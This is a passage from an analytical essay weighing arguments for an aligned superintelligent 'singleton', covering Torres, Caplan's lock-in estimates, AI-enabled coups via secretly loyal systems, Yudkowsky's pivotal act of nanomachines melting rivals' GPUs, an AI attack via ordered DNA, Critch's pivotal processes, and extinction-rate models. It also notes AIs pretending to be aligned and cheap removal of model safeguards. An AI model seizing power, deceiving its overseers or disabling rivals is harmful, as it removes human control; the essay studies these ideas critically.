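Torres argues for the supersingleton by eliminating the alternatives, so the argument depends on the list of alternatives being complete. In 2016, Torres had suggested others, including drugs or genetic changes that make people more empathetic, intelligence enhancements that might make them less accident-prone, and police work that matches particular kinds of extremist with the weapons they are likely to choose. None of these looks sufficient alone, and the first two would take generations unless almost everyone adopted them. Still, anyone who calls a friendly superintelligence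 "the only plausible escape" has to show that a combination of weaker measures would fail.

### What a machine would add

A human world government could also be a singleton, so the case for a superintelligent one depends on what it would do better than a human government. The obvious advantages are speed, constant attention and incorruptibility.

Torres borrows an argument for speed from Yudkowsky. A human brain that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. This speed would help greatly in working out who had ordered which chemicals and why, but less in getting a police drone across a city or finding out whether a vaccine protects people over several months.

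Software can pay constant attention because it doesn't get tired or bored. But ordinary classifiers already do this in Bostrom's Panopticon, so it is a reason to automate surveillance, not to hand over the government to a superintelligence.

Calling a superintelligent ruler "friendly" assumes that it is incorruptible. Such a machine could have goals that its makers did not intend, or carry out secret instructions that one of them put there, even though it has no relatives to enrich and can't be bribed with property. The word "friendly" rules out both possibilities by definition. Few people would deny that a wise, benevolent and tireless ruler would govern better than a committee of politicians, but it has always been hard to find one and make sure it stays that way.

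*Agential Risks* puts superintelligence first on its list of agents that might destroy the world. Torres agreed at the time with the experts who considered it the greatest long-term threat to human survival, partly because of its speed. If it turned hostile, it could be well into killing people before anyone realized that it might.

A commenter on philosophytorres's post objected that a singleton would only exchange known risks for unknown ones. It might be unfriendly, and it might have to fight nuclear-armed states and other AIs to take power. If it ever halted, everything that depended on it would fail, with nothing to take its place. Torres called these good points and replied that the thesis could be put another way: if the threat from lone actors becomes widespread, it matters even more that researchers learn to control superintelligence. This version is more defensible than the claim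 that a singleton is necessary, but much weaker. It gives people a reason to work on alignment without showing that humanity will go extinct if there is no singleton.

A singleton is meant to keep the peace, so the risk of war on the way to creating one is a serious problem for the proposal. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) warn that a state could use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or the superintelligence could fight for domination for itself. They reverse Torres's order and want states to agree to a universal peace treaty first, so that superintelligence does not arrive in a world where war is still normal.

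### Torres changes position

In a 2022 article for *The Washington Post*, Torres wrote that a superintelligence told to bring about world peace might break into government systems and launch every nuclear weapon, because there can be no war without people. Programmers could forbid that plan, but the superintelligence might find another. According to 24tv.ua's *Штучний інтелект загрожує людству повним вимиранням*, a Ukrainian account of the article, Torres wanted researchers to slow or even pause their work on AI, and governments to force them to if they refused.

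A year later, Torres no longer found the arguments for AI-caused extinction convincing. In the Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres complains that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone on Earth. Those who fear it can answer that a superintelligence would have technologies that look like magic to humans. Torres replies that once magic is allowed, anything could happen, including nothing bad. Torres remains "quite skeptical" of the fears in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025).

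The reply about magic is not enough to dismiss the danger, because people can reasonably expect to lose to a much better chess player without knowing which moves will beat them. But it does weaken the 2019 argument, since nobody can explain how a guardian would find every plot, make almost no false arrests and never go wrong. Anyone who rejects a prediction of extinction because it depends on a superintelligence's unexplained powers should also reject a prediction of rescue that depends on them.

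### Rule without rivals

Suppose that the machine works and that it does prevent extinction. The next worry is that nobody could ever get rid of it.

*The Totalitarian Threat*, a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers how long such rule might last. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, partly because their successors could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its leaders would have no freer, richer countries to compare it with. Caplan also feared that longer lives could remove the problem of succession, since a dictator who didn't die would not have to trust an heir. A superintelligent ruler would have both advantages from the start.

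Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses about human governments. But the chance is 250 times higher with one country than with no fall in the number, so only a very large error would make the difference unimportant.

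Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and clerks to process arrests, and sometimes those people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing them. A head of state or a company's leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them, or developers could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the government and army later buy. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan how to seize power. These plans work better if the AI does exactly what the plotters intend, so progress on alignment does not reduce the danger unless people also settle whom the systems should obey.

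Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* puts this worry more bluntly, asking why billionaires who controlled a superintelligence would share its benefits with the poor. Selfish owners might still want the superintelligence to prevent plagues, which would kill them too, so the question is more about how people would live than whether they would survive.

A ruler with good intentions could also cause permanent harm through value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values so firmly that later generations can't change it. If the people of 1700 had built a perfectly obedient guardian, they might have told it to protect property, which then included enslaved people. It could have treated every slave revolt and abolitionist society as a threat to the peace. Moral progress since then has depended heavily on people who defied the authorities, and nobody has a good reason to think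 it is complete.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical analogies for such a lock-in. When a smarter and better organized party arrives in a place, it usually rebuilds it to suit itself, and the earlier inhabitants can't undo the new system. The analogy is weaker for an aligned superintelligence, because nobody designed past conquerors to serve the people they conquered. The loss of control could also be slow. *On Visions of a Good Future for Humanity* describes a superintelligence that first leaves people free in areas it cares little about and then gradually narrows those areas, so that no single step seems worth resisting.

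Robin Hanson objects that a world government would decay with nothing to replace it. He has argued on his blog that large organizations rot as they age, much as old software does, and that the world stays healthy because new competitors replace the rotten ones. A world government would have no competitors. He has also compared it to a person whose mood changes every month and who will die in the first month that the mood turns suicidal. When there are many nations, one government's self-destructive decisions usually leave most of the world intact. A superintelligence might not age as bureaucracies do, and copies of it could check one another, but they could all make the same mistake because they would share a design.

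Space may limit any such government. In 2018, Torres argued that colonizing space would probably lead to catastrophic wars, partly because the distances would be too great for one authority to keep order. As *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) recounts, Torres wanted people to delay colonization for as long as possible. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called this Hobbesian picture largely flawed and feared that such arguments would delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If Torres is right about the distances, a singleton could remain one only by keeping everyone close to home. Its subjects would then be safe from interstellar war but confined to a region where a single failure could reach all of them.

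### Guardians with limited powers

Defenders of a singleton can reply that it need not govern much. Yudkowsky's Sysop was meant to block attacks and otherwise leave people alone. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a similar "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts but intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as murder. It then changes that person's intention without the person noticing. Because everyone else still chooses freely, Savulescu and Persson think the loss of freedom would be small compared with the murders prevented.

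A guardian like this could allow political parties, new religions and changes in taste, since none of these threatens to kill everyone. That answers much of Caplan's worry, because a totalitarian state interferes with everything. But the guardian would still have to watch everything, because someone could start a plague at home. It would also have to decide what counts as a threat, which would sometimes be hard. For example, whether a campaign to switch off the guardian is a threat to humanity or a legitimate political movement depends on whether the guardian is needed.

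The limits also don't add a separate layer of safety, because an aligned machine will respect them and a misaligned one is strong enough to ignore them. The people who should notice a violation may not understand what the machine is doing. Under an ordinary constitution, courts, elections and newspapers can each catch a failure that the others miss, but when the ruler is far more intelligent than its subjects, all three depend on the same human ability to check its work, so they would probably fail together.

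Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) proposes a temporary AI Nanny that would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and control a large force of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would work to abolish disease and scarcity, and it would suppress technologies that threatened its mission. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

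The time limit is an improvement on permanent rule, and the condition about majorities would give people a kind of veto, but neither is easy to build. Goertzel's design requires engineers to specify goals that a very capable machine will interpret correctly for two centuries, which is a large part of the alignment problem that the Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve. The majority condition also depends on what people would think of an action if they knew about it, and the Nanny itself would make that estimate. And if the deadline arrived before anyone had a safe successor, the Nanny would have to either stay in power past it or hand control to a dangerous system.

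It is also unclear whether the Nanny counts as a superintelligence. Goertzel suggested that its mildly superhuman intelligence might be as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of apes. By most standards, that is a superintelligence. If a system much closer to human level would be enough to keep the peace, the Nanny is a counterexample to the premise that a superintelligence is needed.

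In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed another answer to lock-in, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In principle, a guardian built in 1700 could then turn against slavery. The proposal assumes that people's improved wishes would agree enough to be useful, and that a machine could work out what those wishes are. Nobody could check the machine's answer independently, because nobody would have the extra knowledge and development on which those wishes depend.

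*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason not to leave these matters to a superintelligence. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before it arrives. Nobody yet knows who would end up in control, so almost everyone could gain from fair terms. Once one group has control, it has much less reason to agree to them.

### Tyranny or extinction

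A singleton could therefore reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose it lowers the chance of extinction by *p* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *q*, and that such tyranny is *t* times as bad as extinction. The benefit outweighs the harm if *p* > *q* × *t*.

Caplan's guesses make *q* about 25 percentage points. If the background extinction rate stays at one in a thousand per year, humanity has a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years. A singleton that removed all of that risk would be worth having if the tyranny were less than about 2.5 times as bad as extinction. If the rate stays at one in ten thousand per year, the chance of extinction over the same period is only about 10 per cent, and the tyranny would have to be less than about 0.4 times as bad as extinction. Both calculations leave out the transition risk, so they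 overstate the case for a singleton.

The value of *t* depends on one's ethical views. For those who care mainly about humanity's long-term potential, an unbreakable tyranny and extinction are both existential catastrophes, so *t* is close to 1. Torres called an existential catastrophe that humanity survives a "stagnation risk", and compared its victims' prospects to those of present-day North Koreans or Paleolithic people. Many North Koreans presumably prefer their lives to death, which suggests that *t* is below 1.

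What Torres calls further-loss views hold that extinction is bad partly because it prevents things from ever existing, such as future happy people or a finished science. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should generally prefer a dull, stable tyranny to extinction, as long as life under it is worth living.

Equivalence views, such as Torres's, hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death involved in getting there. On such a view, the violent deaths of 8 billion people would be a terrible harm, but the empty centuries afterwards would add nothing to it. If the population stayed at 8 billion and each person lived to 80, a tyranny would govern about 100 billion people over a thousand years. Someone who counts harm to all of them could easily conclude that *t* is well above 1, and so reject the bargain that Torres recommended in 2019.

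Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about. They would see little appeal in a guardian that kept humanity in existence against its will.

The worst tyrannies could also contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats superintelligence as both a possible cause of such suffering and a possible way to prevent it. People who give suffering the most weight may therefore care more about what kind of singleton it is than about whether it prevents human extinction.

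All of this assumes the tyranny would be permanent. If Palladium is right that rulers without rivals split into factions, lasting tyranny is less likely and *t* is smaller. But *p* is also smaller, because the guardian's protection would end too, and people would probably be out of practice at defending themselves.

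## The argument from rival AIs

Torres wanted a superintelligent ruler to protect people from one another, while Yudkowsky's later argument is about protecting them from the next group to build a powerful AI. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do more or less any cognitive work people can. In this debate, "AGI" usually means a system that is already a superintelligence or could soon become one.

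The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people when he set it out in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). It has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI aligns it but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of all the others.

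Critch accepts the first two steps and rejects the third.

Simple arithmetic shows why the second step is plausible. If each project independently has a 10 per cent chance of launching an AGI that kills everyone, five projects give a 41 per cent chance of extinction and twenty give 88 per cent. A careful builder can remove only its own 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and real projects copy each other's methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. That would lower the totals, but one careless builder could still cause extinction.

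### Why a harmless AI is not enough

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, argues that there is limited time to prevent this. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build a system that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky expects five other groups to have that ability two years after the leader. If all the powerful groups agreed to hold back, they would only extend the time limit, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

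A cautious company might decide to build only AIs that are too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop a competitor (his example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leading developer must perform a pivotal act, using an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from causing such a disaster.

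His usual example is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU in the world. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He says it would be easier to align an AI to carry out the act he really has in mind, but that act would be just as politically unacceptable.

Yudkowsky thinks a weaker AI could not stop every rival AI project. People can't do this today because the rivals who would resist are about as capable as they are. An AI that succeeded would have to do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves, and an AI with that ability is dangerous. He gives the example of using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but would not stop any laboratory. An AI capable of a pivotal act is more like the core of a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its design keeps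 it from melting down.

He sets a low standard for alignment and would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. So "aligned" here means roughly that the system does one job for its builders without killing everyone. Torres's friendly ruler would have to meet a much higher standard.

But melting the chips once would not protect people for long, because they could make more. The nanomachines would have to keep melting new ones, even if governments objected. An organization that could do this indefinitely would be very close to Bostrom's singleton, even if it made no other laws.

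### Giving the AI an easier job

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether the first AGI could do something less drastic. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many groups would have it, and one of them would increase its AGI's intelligence until the AGI destroyed the world. Ngo suggested using the period before then to have AI work on the alignment problem faster than humans can.

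Yudkowsky replied that having an AI solve alignment would be more dangerous than having it design nanomachines. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he would rather it knew as little as possible about either. Ngo thought an AI might come to understand the world much better than people do without trying to change it. For instance, it might become superhuman at proving theorems and have no goals outside mathematics.

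Yudkowsky didn't rule that out. He said that if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of one hard conjecture, it might be worth building a fairly shallow AI to find the proof. AI has since made dramatic progress in mathematics without causing a catastrophe, but no theorem has stopped a rival from building an AI. Ngo's proposal depends on whether alignment research is more like proving theorems or manipulating people, and the research has elements of both.

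### Four assumptions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, written in reply to Yudkowsky's list, he says that AI systems are much more likely to disempower humanity than humans are to kill themselves with destructive physical technologies. Yet he calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". Their disagreement largely concerns four assumptions behind the first-builder argument:

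1. Attack beats defence.
2. The first AGI will be far more powerful than its nearest rival.
3. An AGI will be misaligned unless its builders solve a very hard problem.
4. States cannot stop the rivals by ordinary means.

Yudkowsky shows how powerful an attack could be by describing an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. The AI persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory makes microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He thinks a superintelligence could do at least this much. Nobody could respond after such an attack, so only the threat of retaliation could deter it, and an AI that didn't need humans might not fear retaliation.

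Christiano doubts that AI would go from harmless to building lethal nanomachines in one leap. Before any AI could build them, slightly weaker ones would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have transformed human research. The defenders would therefore have powerful AI too. A reader of Critch's post argued similarly that a safe AI in the lead could develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements, all without shutting anyone down. The reader later acknowledged that the safe project might lose its lead, because safety takes time and money. Hacking with current AI gives some evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more, but nobody can yet test this for nanomachines.

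The argument assumes that rivals are only a little behind the leader in time, which is why it must hurry, but too weak to fight back. Both can be true only if capabilities rise so steeply that a lead of a few months leaves rivals helpless. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains. Christiano expects AIs to get gradually better at research, including AI research, without one of them suddenly improving itself beyond everyone else's reach. He still thinks AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognizably within years, or possibly months. So far, the leading companies have stayed fairly close together, though that could change. If they stay close, a company six months ahead will have better products and perhaps better weapons, but it won't be able to disarm the United States and China.

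Yudkowsky argues that misalignment is the default, partly because engineers cannot let an AI try to kill them and then correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, where they get only one try. Some failures, such as pretending to be aligned, may also appear only once the AI is clever enough to pretend well. Christiano agrees that there may be only one critical try, but he thinks researchers can first learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, including experiments on deception.

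Even if Yudkowsky is right about this, the argument works only if alignment is hard enough for the rivals to fail and easy enough for the leader to succeed while racing against them. That could happen if the leader were much more careful, but then it could publish its method. Yudkowsky says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A successful builder would have worked out at least the first few chapters. Sharing them wouldn't stop someone who ignored the advice or wanted to do harm, but it would leave fewer builders to stop.

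Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky on the weakness of states. He says that a policy of "don't build powerful AI" requires a kind of cooperation that has often failed, even when the dangers were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. Still, the chance he gives governments of restricting powerful computers is much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving at all.

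Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would oppose the pivotal act. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond strongly and effectively. If they are competent enough to stop one company from taking over the world, they can probably also close other dangerous laboratories on their own territory. Closing one in a hostile nuclear state would be much harder, so the assumption that governments will not stop rival laboratories is more plausible for foreign rivals than for domestic ones.

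Christiano proposes instead that many aligned AIs reduce the danger in small steps, none of which would have to be pivotal. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs had already repaired most of the world's insecure computers, a hostile one would have fewer to steal. If this works, humanity does not need a singleton to survive the arrival of rival AIs, but it would still rely heavily on aligned AIs, which carry out all three parts of the plan.

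### A plan that frightens everyone else

Critch objects that the third step does not follow from the other two, because a company with AGI doesn't have to use it to shut down its rivals. Well before then, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't need to impose its own judgement on the world by force at the last minute.

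One commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts have considered this option but are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations to act, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. That seems true of many of them. Critch's argument shows that demonstrations are a possible alternative to a forcible act, but someone has to estimate how well they would work before choosing between the two.

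He also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. The methods he considers include wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, using AI-written media campaigns to get them shut down, and threatening any of these. A laboratory with this plan would need staff who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its staff would come to distrust any new colleague who had doubts. If the team got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

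Competitors would probably find out, since people change jobs. They would then fear for their physical safety and race harder, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the laboratory's chief executive should worry too, because developers who are willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

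These are predictions about how people would behave, and Critch gives no example of a laboratory that has tried the plan. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI laboratories to shut down their rivals by force, but was relieved that the successful laboratories did not seem to agree with them. Most of the harms he describes also depend on the plan becoming known. Keeping it secret would be risky, because a secret plan to disable everyone else's computers would frighten people even more when it leaked.

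### Pivotal processes

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning that destruction.

Critch therefore proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, an "AI immune system", the whole internet becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters, others built them, and each country installed its own, but a pivotal act if one company imposed it all on the world. Critch thinks a process would be safer, because the world would not change all at once,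 and easier, because nobody would alarm others by trying to change everything alone. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what "more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan would include drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's plan sounded less scary only because it was vaguer. He had answered the earlier post by suggesting that Critch start with a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because that should be vastly simpler.

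Yudkowsky is right that the finished system would be coercive whoever built it, because an emitter network that covered only willing countries would leave the others free to build what they like. Other readers raised a technical problem. Software that can recognize a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it. A false alarm could also cause an attack on equipment in another country.

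But it still matters who does the coercing. Most people would rather pay taxes to an elected government than the same amount to an armed gang. If several states have to agree at each stage, they can stop when something goes wrong, which people could not do once a laboratory had released its nanomachines. A pivotal process is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it is slower, and it doesn't make the world safer if a reckless company builds its AGI before the states have agreed.

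The choice between a pivotal act and a pivotal process therefore depends largely on how much time there is. Dozens of governments would struggle to build an immune system within Yudkowsky's three months to two years. But they could start long before anyone had AGI, whereas a company cannot perform an AGI-powered pivotal act until it has AGI. The international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares now advocate is much closer to a pivotal process than to a pivotal act. If governments could stop rival AIs with treaties, inspections and ordinary electronics, an aligned superintelligence would not be needed to prevent rival AIs from causing extinction.

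### Aligning one system

Yudkowsky and Critch disagree about what the first builder should do with an aligned AGI. Nielsen thinks alignment is the wrong main goal. In *ASI existential risk*, he imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system might refuse, but the cultist could ask a different system.

Nielsen gives several reasons to expect rival AIs to exist. Armies will not accept an AI that hides dangerous knowledge from them, and neither will many open-source developers or people who value truth for its own sake. These groups can also adapt the techniques that make models safe to build less safe ones. Removing safeguards is already cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic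 agent. Nielsen also argues that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, while alignment depends on a changing social agreement about what an AI should refuse to do. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be much easier to build than aligned ones.

He applies similar reasoning to Yudkowsky's present hope of making people more intelligent. More intelligent humans would also understand more about how to cause catastrophes, and a way to cause one would be just as dangerous whether a human or an AI found it.

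Nielsen then argues that alignment work can make things worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped ChatGPT become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a heavily funded race to superintelligence. Nielsen expects this pattern to keep repeating, because an AI is easier to sell if it does what customers, governments and the media want. He believes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

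The example is plausible, but nobody knows how much later the race would have started without this method. Nielsen also tells people to work on something else because the market will always supply plenty of alignment research. If that is true, a company that loses one alignment researcher will hire another, and the departure will barely slow the race. The point about the market is therefore a good reason to think that other work would be more useful, but it weakens the charge that each additional alignment researcher brings extinction closer.

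### Nielsen's criticism of himself

Seven weeks after publishing the talk, Nielsen added a postscript in which he looked for its weaknesses. Many readers had taken him to mean that nobody should align AI. He thinks that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but that its safety also depends on the world around it. He compares this to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. The swimmer probably needs stronger arms, but will eventually get slower by doing nothing except lifting weights.

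He also made larger concessions. His version of the vulnerable world hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's, because he considers only cheap and easy ways to end humanity, while Bostrom also allows for expensive ones. Superintelligence may not fit his version at first, since the earliest systems will probably be extremely expensive, but he assumes they will get cheaper. If they stayed expensive, governments would have far fewer builders to watch.

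Nielsen also gives a sceptic's reply based on history. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin, but people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better governance helped a lot, but thinks it would be foolish to assume that it will improve quickly enough this time. On what people should do instead of alignment, he writes "I wish I knew". He favours strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies, but he can't see a complete path from that to safety, and he worries that such work will increasingly depend on the companies' own AI.

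None of this shows that humanity can do without an aligned superintelligence. Nielsen argues that having one would not be enough, because it would not stop other people from building different ones. This extends Yudkowsky's point about the sponge to much more powerful systems. Yudkowsky assumes that a rival's AI will kill everyone because its makers can't control it, but in Nielsen's cultist example the AI does exactly what its user asks. Even freely sharing perfect alignment techniques would therefore not remove the danger.

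Nielsen describes two ways to prevent the conflicts that many aligned superintelligences would cause. A single organization that controls an aligned superintelligence, or is one, could rise to "totalitarian dominance" and prevent them, or people could develop forms of governance that barely exist today. He prefers the second. Nielsen argues against making alignment the main goal, but anyone who accepts his premises and thinks such governance is unachievable is left with only the first option, so his essay can be used to argue for a single aligned ruler.

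The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the related objection that if the world is heading for a singleton anyway, alignment is the aim after all, because everything depends on that one system's goals. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of the aim, and a part that companies will pay for in any case. He thinks alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely, but has also brought closer the date when one could appear, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated". Alignment work could have both effects if it speeds up every company at once, so that powerful AI arrives sooner but nobody gets far enough ahead to rule alone. In that case, Yudkowsky's first builder would have an aligned superintelligence but still be unable to stop the others.

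## Models of how fast humanity might destroy itself

Governments could in principle remove the danger from rival AIs by stopping people from building them. The more ambitious version of the necessity claim is that even then, some other invention would wipe out humanity, because the background extinction rate would not fall far enough. Several people have tried to model that rate and how it changes over time.

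*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the chance of surviving to time T as exp(−∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt), where r(t) is the yearly rate of extinction risk at time t. The integral is the total of that rate over all the years up to T. A total of 1 leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival, and a total of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000. If the rate stays constant above zero, the total grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total stays below some finite limit forever.

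A falling rate does not guarantee this, because it may fall too slowly. Here are the chances of survival for three rates that all start at 0.1 per cent a year:

| How the rate changes | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| Falls to a half after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, and so on | 50% | 9% | 1% |
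| Falls to a quarter after 1,000 years, a ninth after 2,000, and so on | 61% | 40% | 37% |

In the middle row, extinction is still certain, though it takes much longer. In the bottom row, the chance of survival levels off at about 37 per cent.

Surviving forever is a very strict standard, however. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than one chance in 870,000 of ending humanity in a given year. If the human-caused risk fell to one in 870,000 and stayed there, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 600,000 years. Eventual extinction would still be certain, but that would hardly be a reason to build a superintelligence now. The persistence premise matters only if the risk stays much higher than that, so the question is what might lower it.

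### A world full of geneticists

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilizations. He models a civilization that can be destroyed only by someone releasing a germ that kills everyone. E people are able to release such a germ, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The yearly rate of extinction is then about E × P, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7.

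Sotos estimated E by counting experienced genetics authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found roughly 180,000. With that many actors, the median survival time is about 39 years if P is one in ten million and about 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. Sotos concludes that civilization will probably last decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. But nobody has measured P, and the median falls below 1,000 years only if P is above about four in a billion.

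Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would destroy civilization whatever the punishment, and this can be used to estimate P. Suppose geneticists are like everyone else, and 6,000 new ones gain the necessary experience each year as others retire. A would-be destroyer then joins the profession about once every 170 years. If each one promptly tries and succeeds, P is about three in 100 million and the median survival time is about 115 years. But this estimate depends on a guess, and some people willing to destroy civilization may not want to kill everyone.

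Sotos assumes that people who publish in genetics could make a germ that kills everyone, and this may be his weakest assumption. Someone can publish in the field for decades without learning how to make one, or even whether one is possible. If only one in a thousand of these authors could do it, the median would rise from 39 years to 39,000. But E could also be too low, because better tools might let untrained people do what only experts can do now. With 180 million actors and the same P, the median would be two weeks.

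The model also assumes that every release is lethal. If only one in a hundred were, the 39 years would become 3,900, but humanity would also suffer a failed attack about every 55 years. People would surely change how they run laboratories after the first few, so E and P would not stay constant. The arithmetic therefore greatly understates the danger of a germ that always works, because no failed attacks would come first to warn people.

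Sotos's assumption that the actors are independent matters less than it might seem. If several of them belong to one sect and would act together, he counts one danger as several and so underestimates the chance of survival. Copycats make no difference in his model, because nobody would be left to copy the first attack.

People also differ in how dangerous they are, whereas Sotos gives everyone the same P. If the average is the same, these differences make survival slightly less likely. For example, if two people each have a 10 per cent chance of ending the world, the chance of survival is 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none. With probabilities as small as Sotos's, the effect is negligible unless a few people are almost certain to act. The differences matter more for prevention, because if a hundred people account for most of the risk,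 stopping them would remove most of it, provided that someone could find them.

Uncertainty about P has a large effect in the opposite direction when it applies to everyone at once. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in ten million for everybody or one in a billion for everybody. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives humanity about one chance in 9,000 of lasting 1,000 years. The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival in each case and then average the results, which gives about 42 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the case where P is one in a billion. Each year of survival would also be evidence for this lower value. After a century without a catastrophe, the chance that P is one in ten million would have dropped from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent, so the estimated rate would have fallen by more than two thirds without anyone making the world safer.

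### Explaining the empty sky

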